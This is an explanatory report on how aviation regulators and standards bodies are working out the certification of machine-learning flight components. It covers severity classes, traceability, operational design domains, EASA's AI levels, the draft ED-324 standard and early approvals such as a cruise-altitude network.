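# Certifying AI-Enabled Flight Systems: What Is Not Yet Known About Predictability and Crew Teaming

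## What must be shown before a flight system is certified?

Certification is a regulator's finding that an aircraft design, or equipment on the aircraft, meets the safety rules. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Before the equipment enters service, the manufacturer must show that failures will be rare enough given the harm they could do, and that pilots can operate the equipment safely, even when part of it has failed. Both are harder to show for the components manufacturers now want to install that learn their behaviour from data, such as a camera system that recognises a runway or a taxiway sign. Engineers struggle to specify exactly what these components should do and to check that they do it, and pilots may misjudge what the components will do next.

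### Severity and probability

The central US rule on equipment for large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness regulations. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable way to comply. Its severity classes and probability terms match EASA's.

The work begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers ask what would happen if each function of the aeroplane stopped working or worked incorrectly. Each answer is a failure condition, which is an effect on the aircraft or its occupants caused by one or more failures. The engineers grade each condition by how severely it affects the aeroplane, the crew and everyone else on board. The grade sets the safety objective, which is the highest average probability the rules allow for that condition. It also sets the development assurance level (DAL), which is how rigorously engineers must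 develop the function and the items that perform it.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Usual DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra work for the crew | about 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or extra work; possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
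| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; a crew too burdened to do its tasks reliably; serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | about 10⁻⁹ | A |

The probabilities are averages over the life of a fleet. If a thousand aeroplanes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, they fly 90 million hours in total, and a failure condition at 10⁻⁹ per hour would be expected 0.09 times. "Extremely improbable" in the rule therefore means that the event is not expected to happen to any aeroplane of the type. For minor conditions the figure is only a reference, and the applicant need not calculate a probability.

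The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from a rough estimate. In the 1960s, the British authority that certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aeroplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept the number because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable, but it does not accept a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the event can happen.

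An older principle also applies, that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. A design therefore needs backups. Engineers calculate the probability of a catastrophe by combining failures in a fault tree, a diagram that runs from the failure condition down to the part failures that could produce it. In a simple example from the circular, one part has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having already failed unnoticed, and a second part fails about once per million hours. The combined probability is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and the FAA treats any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure.

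The assessment may also rely on the crew to notice a failure and deal with it, if doing so needs no exceptional skill. However, the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew error.

### Why software has a level and no failure rate

Fault-tree arithmetic suits parts that fail at random, such as pumps and sensors, for which makers can collect failure rates. A program does not wear out, but any mistake in it is present in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever the inputs that trigger it arrive. Two computers running the same program will therefore fail together if both receive those inputs. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA accordingly says that common practice across aviation is to treat only hardware as subject to random failure, and that the reliability of software is "not quantified per se".

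Engineers can test every case for a simple device, but the FAA holds that exhaustive testing of a complex, integrated system may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states that it and neighbouring systems can be in, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance instead, which is planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. This work is more rigorous when the possible effects of an error are more severe.

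*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the safety objective and the assurance level are connected only through severity. A catastrophic condition calls for a very low probability of failure from the hardware and very rigorous development of the software, and the software guidelines deliberately avoid any notion of failure probability. Some tables, including one in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, print a failure rate next to each assurance level, but Level A software has not been measured to fail less than once in a billion hours.

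Those guidelines are DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA publishes. The first version appeared in 1981 and the current one in 2011, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* summarises its contents as objectives for each stage of development, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that would show they have been satisfied. DO-178C's central demands are requirements, tests derived from them, and what Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C* calls bidirectional traceability, a documented link in both directions between each requirement and the code that carries it out.

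### One requirement, from sentence to test

Suppose, for example, that the hazard assessment for a simplified altitude alert rates the loss of the alert as major, which puts the software at Level C. The engineers write this requirement: once the aeroplane has levelled off at the altitude the pilot selected, the software shall switch on the alert whenever the aeroplane is more than 300 feet above or below that altitude and is not flying an approach.

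A more detailed requirement then names the inputs and the comparison. The alert is on if the aeroplane has levelled off, it is not on approach, and the deviation exceeds 300 feet. A programmer turns this into a few lines of code and records which lines implement which requirement. A reviewer can then check that every requirement has been implemented, and trace the code back to the requirements to find any behaviour that nobody asked for. Both checks are equally important.

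Testers derive the tests from the requirement, not from the code. The alert should stay silent at a deviation of 299 feet and sound at 301 feet, whether the aircraft is above or below the selected altitude. On approach it should stay silent at any deviation. The testers then measure structural coverage, or how much of the code the tests have exercised. At Level C, every statement must have run. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough for the alert's three conditions: one with all three true, and one for each condition made false while the other two stay true. If a line has never run, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line doesn't belong in the code.

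This process gives a reason for every behaviour, but not the probability that the alert will fail. If the alert sounds at 301 feet, an engineer can point to the line of code that triggered it and the requirement that called for that line. But the 300 feet in the requirement may itself be a bad choice, and code that implements it correctly would still carry out that choice. Developers therefore have to check separately that the requirements are complete and correct.

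### The same steps with a trained image classifier

Developers train a model on examples instead of writing the rule by which it decides. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure for a deep neural network, a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. Developers collect examples and divide them into three sets. They pass the training set through the network repeatedly, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the error. During training, they use the validation set to check whether the network has begun to memorise its examples instead of learning a pattern that applies to new ones. They hold back the test set until the end and use it to calculate the final score.

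Pai uses an example from airport taxiing that can go through the same steps as the altitude alert. A neural network checks images from a forward-facing camera for "No Entry" signs. Conventional software prepares the images for the network and confirms a sign only after enough detections in a short run of images. The system then warns the crew. The network and this supporting software together form a learned component. A missed or false warning counts as minor because pilots look out for the signs anyway, and the system is an extra layer of protection for when they are distracted.

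Engineers can write the top-level requirement as usual: the system must warn the crew when the aeroplane approaches a "No Entry" sign. They can also grade the consequences of a missed warning in the hazard assessment. The detailed requirement is the difficult part. For the altitude alert, it was a comparison between two numbers. For the sign, it would have to state which of all the pixel arrangements a camera can deliver are "No Entry" signs, in sun and rain, near and far, clean and dirty. No engineer can write that, which is why the developers used training.

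Traceability fails next. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* states that "those links are broken". The detailed requirements are now the network itself, which may be thousands of weights performing basic arithmetic, and no weight corresponds to a phrase in the requirement above it. Developers can still trace the surrounding code, and the program that runs the network, to a definition of the network. They can also show by conventional means that the computer carries out the right multiplications, but this does not show that those multiplications recognise a sign.

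A passed test also supports a narrower conclusion for the sign detector than for the altitude alert. The alert has one threshold, at 300 feet, and a test on each side supports a conclusion about the other altitudes on that side, because the requirement and the code both treat 310 and 340 feet alike. The sign detector's boundaries lie in a space with as many dimensions as the image has pixels, and nobody knows where they are. Success on one photograph is therefore evidence about that photograph and, less certainly, about others like it.

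Statement coverage loses most of its value for a neural network, because the program performs much the same operations on every image. One test with a picture of an empty taxiway may execute nearly every statement without showing whether the detector finds signs. Safety assessment also becomes harder. Engineers normally list the ways in which an item can fail and follow the effects of each, but the FAA says the anomalous behaviour of a trained model may not be identifiable in advance.

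Much of the existing certification process still applies to AI-enabled flight systems, including grading the severity of failures and assuring the hardware and conventional software. The gap is between the AI component's stated purpose and the numerical parameters that make it carry out that purpose.

### Frozen models, stated conditions and unseen inputs

Regulators first ask whether the model keeps changing in service. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is trained beforehand and stays static in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. Engineers can assess a static model once, as part of the design, and assess each later version before its release. A model that adapts in service has no fixed version to assess, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, and the FAA regards this as a research topic. EASA limited its 2024 guidance to models that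 are frozen at the time of approval. Bello and colleagues point out that any change to the frozen network reopens the whole qualification, so developers have to decide on steps such as reducing the precision of the weights to fit a small onboard computer before they freeze it.

No one can list the correct output for every input, so developers state the conditions in which the component is meant to work, called the operational design domain (ODD). EASA distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain of the whole system, which is less detailed. For the sign detector, the system's domain might be taxiing at airports by day. The ODD would also specify the distance and angle of the sign, the height of the sun, rain on the lens, the wear of the paint, and the combinations of these that can occur together. The ODD guides the collection of training data, and incoming data can be compared with it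 during operation. Pai adds that the ODD should characterise how often the various inputs occur, though that is a lot to know about an open-air camera's inputs.

Generalisation is how well the trained model performs on inputs it did not meet in training. Pai gives it a form that safety engineers can use. Let Pr(x) be the probability that input x occurs in operation, and let 1(x) equal 1 if the model answers x wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. The failure probability of the model is then

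Pr(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x), summed over all inputs x.

For a model that answers yes or no, this is the same quantity that machine-learning researchers call the generalisation error, when they count every wrong answer as one and every right answer as zero. The model itself has no randomness in it; the probability comes from the random stream of images it receives. Conventional software could be given a probability on the same grounds, but the guidelines assign one only to hardware. The case for a number is stronger with a trained model, because its developers expect some wrong answers to remain and cannot remove them one by one by reading the code. Pai therefore puts the sign detector into the fault tree with a probability attached, and acknowledges that this departs from conventional practice. Developers have to estimate or bound the true value from samples, since nobody knows Pr(x) exactly.

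### How much the system decides

Severity describes what happens when a component fails. EASA has a separate scale for how the component and the pilot divide the work. The scale began at Level 1 in the 2024 concept paper, while EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, describes four levels, from 0 to 3. Most of the examples below are EASA's. The Level 1A example comes from the trade outlet AIN (2024), and the examples marked "illustrative" only show how the definitions would apply.

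| Level | What the AI does | Authority of the human user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct interaction with the user and no link to a decision | Not in question | Cleaning up recorded cockpit data for later study (illustrative) |
| 1A | Adds to the information the user sees | Full | Camera-based guidance that helps a pilot line up with the runway |
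| 1B | Supports a choice between options | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency, which the pilot confirms or changes |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the user's direction | Full | Continuing an automatic landing at decision height or going around, with the pilot able to override |
| 2B | Shares tasks and reallocates them as the flight develops | Partial | A "virtual co-pilot" in an aeroplane with a reduced crew |
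| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person stepping in on an alert | Limited | One operator supervising a fleet of drones |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | A drone that completes its flight alone (illustrative) |

The cockpit example no longer applies at Level 3, because there may be no one in a cockpit. When EASA (2026) released a draft extension of the concept paper in June, it described operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

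The AI level and the assurance level measure different things, so a system can rank low on one and high on the other. Guidance on a landing display leaves every decision to the pilot, so it ranks low on EASA's AI scale, but a misleading picture close to the ground could do great harm. A system's AI level is also fixed, because it reflects the most the system can do, regardless of what it is doing at the moment.

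The two regulators disagree about how to describe AI's role. EASA uses the term "human-AI teaming" for people and an AI system sharing a task under human oversight, and gives the virtual co-pilot as an example. The FAA maintains that AI "cannot be a copilot", but it can perform autopilot functions and affect how pilots do their work. The FAA is concerned that pilots who think of the system as a colleague may expect it to fail as a colleague would, although its malfunctions are notably different from a person's.

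### Four meanings of "predictable"

Engineers, regulators and pilots all want a predictable system, but "predictable" can mean at least four things: the same input always gives the same output, the behaviour matches a specification, the error rate stays below a known bound, or the crew can foresee what the system will do.

The altitude alert does well on all but the third point. It responds the same way every time to the same inputs. Its behaviour matches a written requirement, and traces and tests support this. For the third point, the applicant has no error rate and relies instead on the rigour of the development process. A pilot can learn the rule from one sentence in a manual and anticipate the alert.

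A static neural network has the first property almost by construction. As Pai explains, a trained model is a fixed mathematical function, so an identical input always produces an identical response, provided that the hardware does its arithmetic the same way each time. If the network misreads an image once, it will misread that image every time, so investigators can replay a recorded failure in the laboratory. This repeatability helps pilots less, because a moving camera outdoors almost never captures the same image twice.

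A frozen sign detector could perform well in most conditions but often miss signs with a low sun behind them. It would be perfectly repeatable, because if it missed a sign in one image, it would miss it every time it was shown that image. But it would not meet its specification, which asks for a warning near a "No Entry" sign, and there would be no detailed requirement to help the developers locate the fault.

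Repeatability does not limit the error rate either. Suppose the detector misses 60% of signs against a low sun and 0.1% of the others. If low sun accounts for one encounter in a hundred, the overall miss rate is 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.7%. At an airport whose main taxiway points at the sunset, so that low sun accounts for one encounter in five, the same detector with the same weights misses about 12%. A bound that holds at the first airport can therefore fail at the second, and developers who do not know how often each condition occurs cannot give a bound for either.

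A detector with a low, well-established error rate could still surprise its pilots every time it erred, if they could see no pattern in the errors. A detector that never works in fog has a poor record in fog, but pilots can easily foresee its failures once they know about them. Foreseeing failures depends on the pilot's mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves. The FAA holds, based on long experience with automation, that pilots need a solid understanding of a system's modes, operation and malfunctions. The imagined detector would give them little to build that understanding from. Two approaches to the same sign, ten minutes apart, can look alike from the cockpit even though the detector works on one and fails on the other, and nobody has mapped the conditions that make the difference. A pilot who has heard the warning on ten evenings therefore has every reason to expect it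 on the eleventh, even if the detector is about to fail.

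## What do regulators ask of machine learning, and what do they say is missing?

Neither EASA nor the FAA has finished its rules for learned components. EASA published a first proposal in November 2025 and had not answered public comments on it by September 2026. The FAA has no detailed rules and agrees with each applicant on what evidence is required. Both agencies take part in a joint committee of manufacturers, authorities and universities that is drafting a standard either agency could adopt.

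### EASA's proposed rules

The proposal, NPA 2025-07, is a notice of proposed amendment, a draft that EASA publishes for comment. It responds to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including requirements on data, record-keeping and human oversight. EASA wants one framework for the areas of aviation named in the Act that can later extend to others. It has written the proposed requirements as detailed specifications, a form of soft law that the agency can issue itself.

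The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them (Levels 1 and 2 on EASA's scale). 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website for drone pilots, lists the proposal's exclusions: systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in service, hybrid AI with a high safety impact, and AI tools that verify other work without an independent human check. If the summary is right, the proposal is slightly broader than EASA's 2024 concept paper, which excluded learned components from anything developed to Level A or B. Some functions whose failure would be hazardous might now qualify.

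Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA on what AI assurance would require. Organisations would have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training, validation and test data represent them. They would have to keep those data sets independent of each other, control the quality of the labels, and record where the data came from. After the system enters service, they would have to track measurable indicators of its performance and keep records that investigators can use. They could change the model only through controlled updates, with the learning done offline.

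The applicant must also assess the risks before asking for approval, including hazards that conventional equipment does not have. According to 120magl, the proposal sorts hazards into five classes, from H1 for deaths to H5 for no effect, and uses the class and a likelihood to set the level of assurance. This scheme resembles the severity table for conventional systems. EASA says the safety impact still adjusts the assurance requirements, as it does for other equipment. The system's authority now affects them too.

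The human-factors requirements cover explanation, shared situational awareness, the division of tasks and the handling of errors. The system must give its user understandable and relevant information about how it reached a result, when the user can act on it. EASA calls this operational explainability and distinguishes it from the more technical explanations that engineers and investigators need. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA adds that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that authorities should ask whether that person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A developer can easily demonstrate that a display gives a reason for each suggestion, but needs an experiment with crews to show that they will understand the reason in time.

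*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists ethics objectives on personal data, unfair bias, environmental and societal effects, human attachment to the system, gaps in competence and the loss of skills. Some of these have little to do with flight safety, but loss of skill affects it because a crew that has let the AI do a task for years may have to take over when the AI fails. EASA planned to deal with over-reliance under human factors, alongside the design of alerts and explanations.

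The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to part of the scheme. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-making authority, and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. This conflicts with Level 2, where systems make some decisions by definition. The association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their processing, which, read strictly, would rule out most deep neural networks. EASA holds that good explanations, monitoring and limits on use can make up for some of what engineers cannot see inside the model.

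The dispute may not affect practice soon. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in the same article that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035 and the first Level 3B approvals in 2050.

EASA plans to propose a general framework, then develop generic guidance and acceptable means of compliance, and then adapt the rules of each aviation domain. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments on the general framework closed in March and that a second proposal will apply it to individual domains. Aircraft manufacturers therefore have a draft of what trustworthy AI should look like, but not yet the text that will connect it to the rules for certifying an aeroplane.

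### Reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3

EASA's concept papers cover topics that its rules do not yet cover. They are not binding, but EASA can make them binding for a particular project, as it did in April 2022 after manufacturers proposed to put neural networks into aircraft. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, an extra requirement for features that the ordinary rules did not foresee. It says that the specifications for small aeroplanes had nothing adequate on explainability or ethics, and it requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in the first concept paper.

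EASA published the newest paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August. It extends the guidance to two more kinds of AI and to Level 3.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. There are no labelled answers to check, as there were with the sign detector's training images, so developers have to justify the simulated scenarios and the reward instead. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of the new paper, reports that EASA now speaks of the correctness, completeness and representativeness of training scenarios as well as of training data.

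In symbolic AI, an engine draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules, called a knowledge base. It may combine them in ways that no programmer wrote out. For example, it might use runway lengths, weather limits and fuel figures to deduce which airport to divert to. Engineers can read every fact in the knowledge base, which is an advantage over a neural network. They still have to show that the knowledge base is complete and that its rules do not combine to give a bad answer, so EASA proposes a separate form of assurance for it.

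For Level 3, the essay describes two substitutes for a person who watches continuously. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate system imitates a person watching continuously. EASA intends both to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight. Delegated oversight seems harder to accept at first because a machine does the overseeing, and its developers would need to specify what an attentive person notices.

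The paper also proposes to give credit for safety gains. Certification has traditionally covered the effects of equipment failure but not the accidents the equipment might prevent. Under the proposal, an applicant who demonstrates a net safety benefit could develop the AI one assurance level lower (Level D instead of Level C, for example), subject to a minimum level and review by an EASA board. The reduction would never apply to catastrophic failure conditions. The benefit is easiest to measure in service, but the applicant wants the reduction before then. EASA partly addresses this problem with "shadow operations", in which the system runs on real flights and gathers data.

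### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw the development of conventional equipment as a V. They write increasingly detailed requirements down the left side, build the item at the bottom, and test increasingly large assemblies up the right side. In 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops camera-based flight aids, added a second V for data and training. The resulting W-shaped process is now the core of learning assurance.

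The steps below follow the order in EASA's guidance. Much of the detail on evidence comes from *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, in which Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, compare the European and American approaches. The last column shows where an accepted method or a common pass mark is missing.

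| Step | Evidence due | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements for the component | Performance targets, the ODD, and a review showing that they are correct and complete | An agreed level of detail for the ODD; common performance targets |
| 2. Data management | Records of collection, labelling and preparation; separate data sets; checks of quality and coverage | A common test of whether the data are sufficient |
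| 3. Planning the learning | The type of model, the training method, the performance measures and the tools | Little; mainly a matter of records |
| 4. Training | A record linking each version of the model to its data and settings; validation results | Little; mainly a matter of records |
| 5. Verifying the trained model | Results on held-back data; a limit on errors for unseen inputs; tests with disturbed inputs | An accepted way to calculate the limit, and a pass mark for it |
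| 6. Implementation | A record of every conversion of the model; the usual software and hardware evidence | Little; existing standards cover most of it |
| 7. Integration | Tests showing that the installed model keeps the performance of the trained one | A common tolerance for differences |
| 8. Independent check of data and learning | A second verification of the data sets and the training results | The same methods as in steps 2 and 5 |
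| 9. Verifying the requirements | Tests of the complete component against its requirements | The same targets as in step 1 |

In step 1, the sign detector's developers would write down how often it must catch a sign and how often it may raise a false warning, and then describe the ODD. EASA calls the ODD a "proxy" for traceability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. In place of the missing trace, engineers can show that the image fell within the conditions for which they trained and tested the network.

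That argument depends on the quality of the ODD. A coarse ODD for the sign detector might include "daylight" but omit the low sun in which the network fails. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, sets out a procedure for writing an ODD and applies it to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression. The resulting ODD was more detailed than those others had written for the same use, but EASA gives developers no rule for deciding whether an ODD is detailed enough.

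Step 2 is to check whether the images cover that ODD. The developers can count the images taken in rain and have a second person check the labels, but they cannot look up how many images of a worn sign in low sun are enough. EASA's research project on the subject, MLEAP, produced a grid for selecting a method, but the applicant still has to make the choice and defend it.

Steps 3 and 4 are closer to familiar engineering. Before training, the developers record which network they will use and how they will judge it. If they want credit for the training process, they must also qualify the tools by showing that they can be trusted for that purpose. EASA prefers that developers rely on evidence about the finished model instead. During training, they keep enough information to trace a model back to its raw data, so that an engineer who later finds a fault can look for its cause.

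Step 5 contains the largest gap. EASA asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs. For example, the sign detector's developers might want to show with 99% confidence that it will miss fewer than 1% of the signs it encounters within its ODD. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the evidence to combine extensive tests with theoretical analysis, and say that practical ways to obtain such limits are still under investigation. Mathematical proofs about networks, in-flight monitoring of the component and automatically generated tests are also still candidates for acceptance.

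Applicants can choose their own performance measures, but that does not solve the problem, because an average can hide misses in low sun. If developers report low-sun results separately, the figure is more useful but rests on a smaller sample. Someone then has to decide how many such categories to report and how bad the worst may be. The W does not settle this for every applicant.

In step 6, the developers move the network from the powerful training computers to the smaller one on the aircraft. They may have to store its weights with fewer digits, which can change an answer near the boundary between "sign" and "no sign". They must document each such change and show that performance does not suffer. Conventional standards cover the code and the electronics, but Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that checking these items one at a time cannot show that the network faithfully reproduces the trained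 version. Developers can only make that comparison in step 7, when the parts run together.

Step 8 checks the data and the learning a second time, and step 9 returns to the original requirements. If the onboard computer changes afterwards, the manufacturer must analyse which earlier results still hold. The W gives an authority an orderly file and makes many mistakes easier to find, but it does not strengthen a weak estimate made in step 5.

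### The unfinished joint standard

EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation, and SAE International, an American one, formed a joint committee in 2019. The committee wants to do for learned components what DO-178C did for software. The two bodies will publish its standard as both ED-324 and ARP6983. If regulators in Europe and the United States both accept it, a manufacturer could follow one process for both.

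*ARP6983 / ED-324*, the SAE International and EUROCAE committee's August 2025 presentation, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The draft applies to models trained offline on labelled examples, up to Level C. Engineers must do the hazard assessment first, and if it assigns Level A or B, they cannot use the standard. They could use it for the sign detector, whose failure conditions are minor, but not for landing guidance whose failure could be hazardous.

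The presentation also takes a position on Pai's question of whether a trained model can have a probability of failure. It states that a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, while the hardware it runs on can fail at random. But it also describes a performance-based approach with thresholds and accepted errors. These positions are consistent if "correct" means that the model keeps its errors below the agreed threshold. The sign detector could then be correct and still miss signs, and the safety assessment would need to account for the misses, as Pai does in the fault tree.

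The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments from August until mid-September. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, but it missed the June date. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, still lists ED-324 as a draft ahead of a meeting on 7 December 2026 and gives 31 December as the new target.

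Several companion reports are also still in preparation. EUROCAE gives the same target of 31 December for the reports on human factors and information security. The reports on reinforcement learning, worked examples and supporting information for the standard are due on 30 June 2027. The committee has published only its statement of concerns and a taxonomy of terms.

The human-factors report matters most for crews, because the first issue of the standard, ED-324, does not cover human factors. In August 2025 the subgroup responsible for the report had an approved charter and was planning to select examples and identify concerns. The report will assess those concerns but will not be a standard to certify against. An applicant could therefore follow ED-324 completely and have no evidence from that work that pilots can predict what the component will do.

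Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was concerned that ED-324 might not arrive in time to support its rulemaking. The agency also wanted the standard to keep covering air traffic systems as well as aircraft, and to reflect a wide range of practice from real projects. The FAA has a more fundamental objection to the kind of evidence the standard requires.

### The FAA's preference for evidence about the product

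The FAA based its 2024 roadmap on a series of meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023. It plans to use existing certification processes wherever they work and to devise new methods only where they clearly do not. It will start with static models in functions where failure does little harm, and gain experience with experimental, uncrewed and cargo aircraft. When a project raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper, which records how that applicant will show compliance.

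Bezzecchi and colleagues say certification will require AI decisions to be traceable to requirements and open to human understanding or oversight. The roadmap leaves this demand unresolved because it describes the links to requirements as broken. Other evidence has to replace those links, and the FAA prefers evidence from the finished model to evidence from its development history.

In its technical meetings, the agency named six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements:

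- Precision is how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output in the data used to develop it.
- Behaviour covers what the model does inside its ODD, which counts as intended, and outside it, which counts as unintended.
- Expected error is a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions.
- The level of confidence is a quantitative assessment of how good the calculated output is.
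- Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes.
- Data completeness means that the development data cover the valid range of inputs.

Under these definitions, the category of the sign detector's mistake depends on the ODD. If the detector reports a sign in thick fog, and the ODD excludes fog, the FAA would call that unintended behaviour. If it misses a sign in low sun, and the ODD includes low sun, the miss counts as part of the expected error. Developers can therefore change the category of the same weakness by redrawing the ODD.

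The FAA objects that the draft of ED-324 concentrates on how developers work and pays too little attention to the product they install. The objection is reasonable, because a team could document its images carefully, train the network by the agreed plan and still produce a detector that fails when facing the sunset. But measuring the detector's performance does not remove the need for records of how it was developed. An expected error of 0.5% will hold in service only if the test images resemble what the aircraft will encounter, and an authority can judge this only by examining how the team chose those images.

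In practice, EASA and the FAA differ in emphasis. EASA also demands performance measurements and a limit on generalisation error, and the FAA also demands complete data. A manufacturer preparing for both would collect much of the same material for each but present it differently.

### Where the lists of gaps agree

Each organisation has set out what existing methods cannot handle. The table compares EASA's concept papers and conference paper, the joint committee's statement of concerns (as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it), and the FAA's roadmap and six characteristics.

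| Subject | EASA | Joint committee | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Behaviour is hard to describe fully through requirements | Usual practice does not suit a design defined by data | Links from requirement to implementation are broken |
| Data | Correctness, completeness and representativeness | Gaps in training data may cause unintended behaviour | Coverage of all valid inputs |
| Inputs not met in training | Generalisation and robustness | Unexpected behaviour is harder to predict and detect | Expected error, confidence and sensitivity |
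| Understanding the model | Limits to human comprehension | Behaviour is hard for designers and users to interpret | A general principle, but not one of the six characteristics |
| People and AI together | Shared authority; too much or too little trust | Left to a separate report | People may treat the AI as a colleague |
| Ethics | A separate assessment | Not among its main concerns | Not among the six characteristics |

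In the first three rows, all three organisations accept that a trained model lacks the usual detailed requirements, that its data must take over part of their role, and that success on known data does not guarantee success on new data. On the last point, EASA asks for a limit on the generalisation error, while the FAA asks for the expected error and a level of confidence. Both requests depend on how often each kind of input will occur in service, which is unknown.

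Regulators can also use the same term but disagree about what would satisfy it. "Data completeness" might mean at least one image for every combination of weather and distance, or enough images of each combination to estimate an error rate. The second standard could make data collection many times more expensive. Until regulators choose one, two applicants could claim complete data based on very different evidence.

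The differences are wider in the lower rows. EASA treats human-AI teaming as a subject with its own objectives, while the FAA distrusts describing humans and AI as a team, and the joint committee has postponed the matter. None of the FAA's six characteristics measures whether a pilot can tell when the component is about to be wrong. Low sensitivity comes closest, because a model that responds smoothly to small changes may be easier to anticipate, but its response can still be unexpected. EASA's requirement for operational explanations directly concerns the crew, and it is also the hardest of EASA's requirements for engineers to quantify.

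### What has passed a review

In the most fully described case, an American one, Collins Aerospace replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. Collins and the FAA chose this function because a wrong recommendation would do little harm, and they classed it at Level D.

Collins first gave the FAA a paper describing the network, its ODD, the training data, the training procedure and the test results. The two sides then agreed on a means of compliance, and the FAA approved the issue paper that records it. Being one part of a larger system did not exempt the network from any requirements of its assurance level.

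Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that the project shows that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms. One of the three, Darren Cofer, works for Collins. Their conclusion goes a little further than what happened, because agreeing on how an applicant will show compliance is an important step but comes before finding that a particular product complies.

The function was also unusually easy to test. The network replaces an existing algorithm, so engineers can generate as many test flight conditions as computing time allows and compare the network's answers with the old algorithm's. No such algorithm exists for the sign detector, so its developers must collect photographs and have people label them. The cruise-level project therefore tested the certification process more than the problem of specifying what a camera should recognise.

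In Europe, the expected date of the first approval has moved. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency's framework would allow a Level 1 system to be certified in 2025 (Dubois, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Dubois's later report, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named the likely first applications as systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* then gave early 2026 as a possible date for the aircraft-detection system. EASA's September 2026 account of its AI work lists guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved product.

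The agency showed ten AI systems at its conference in Cologne that month. One was a cockpit assistant from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and notice uncertainty when making decisions. Ryan reports that attendees voted for the best projects, but the vote served as publicity rather than a safety review.

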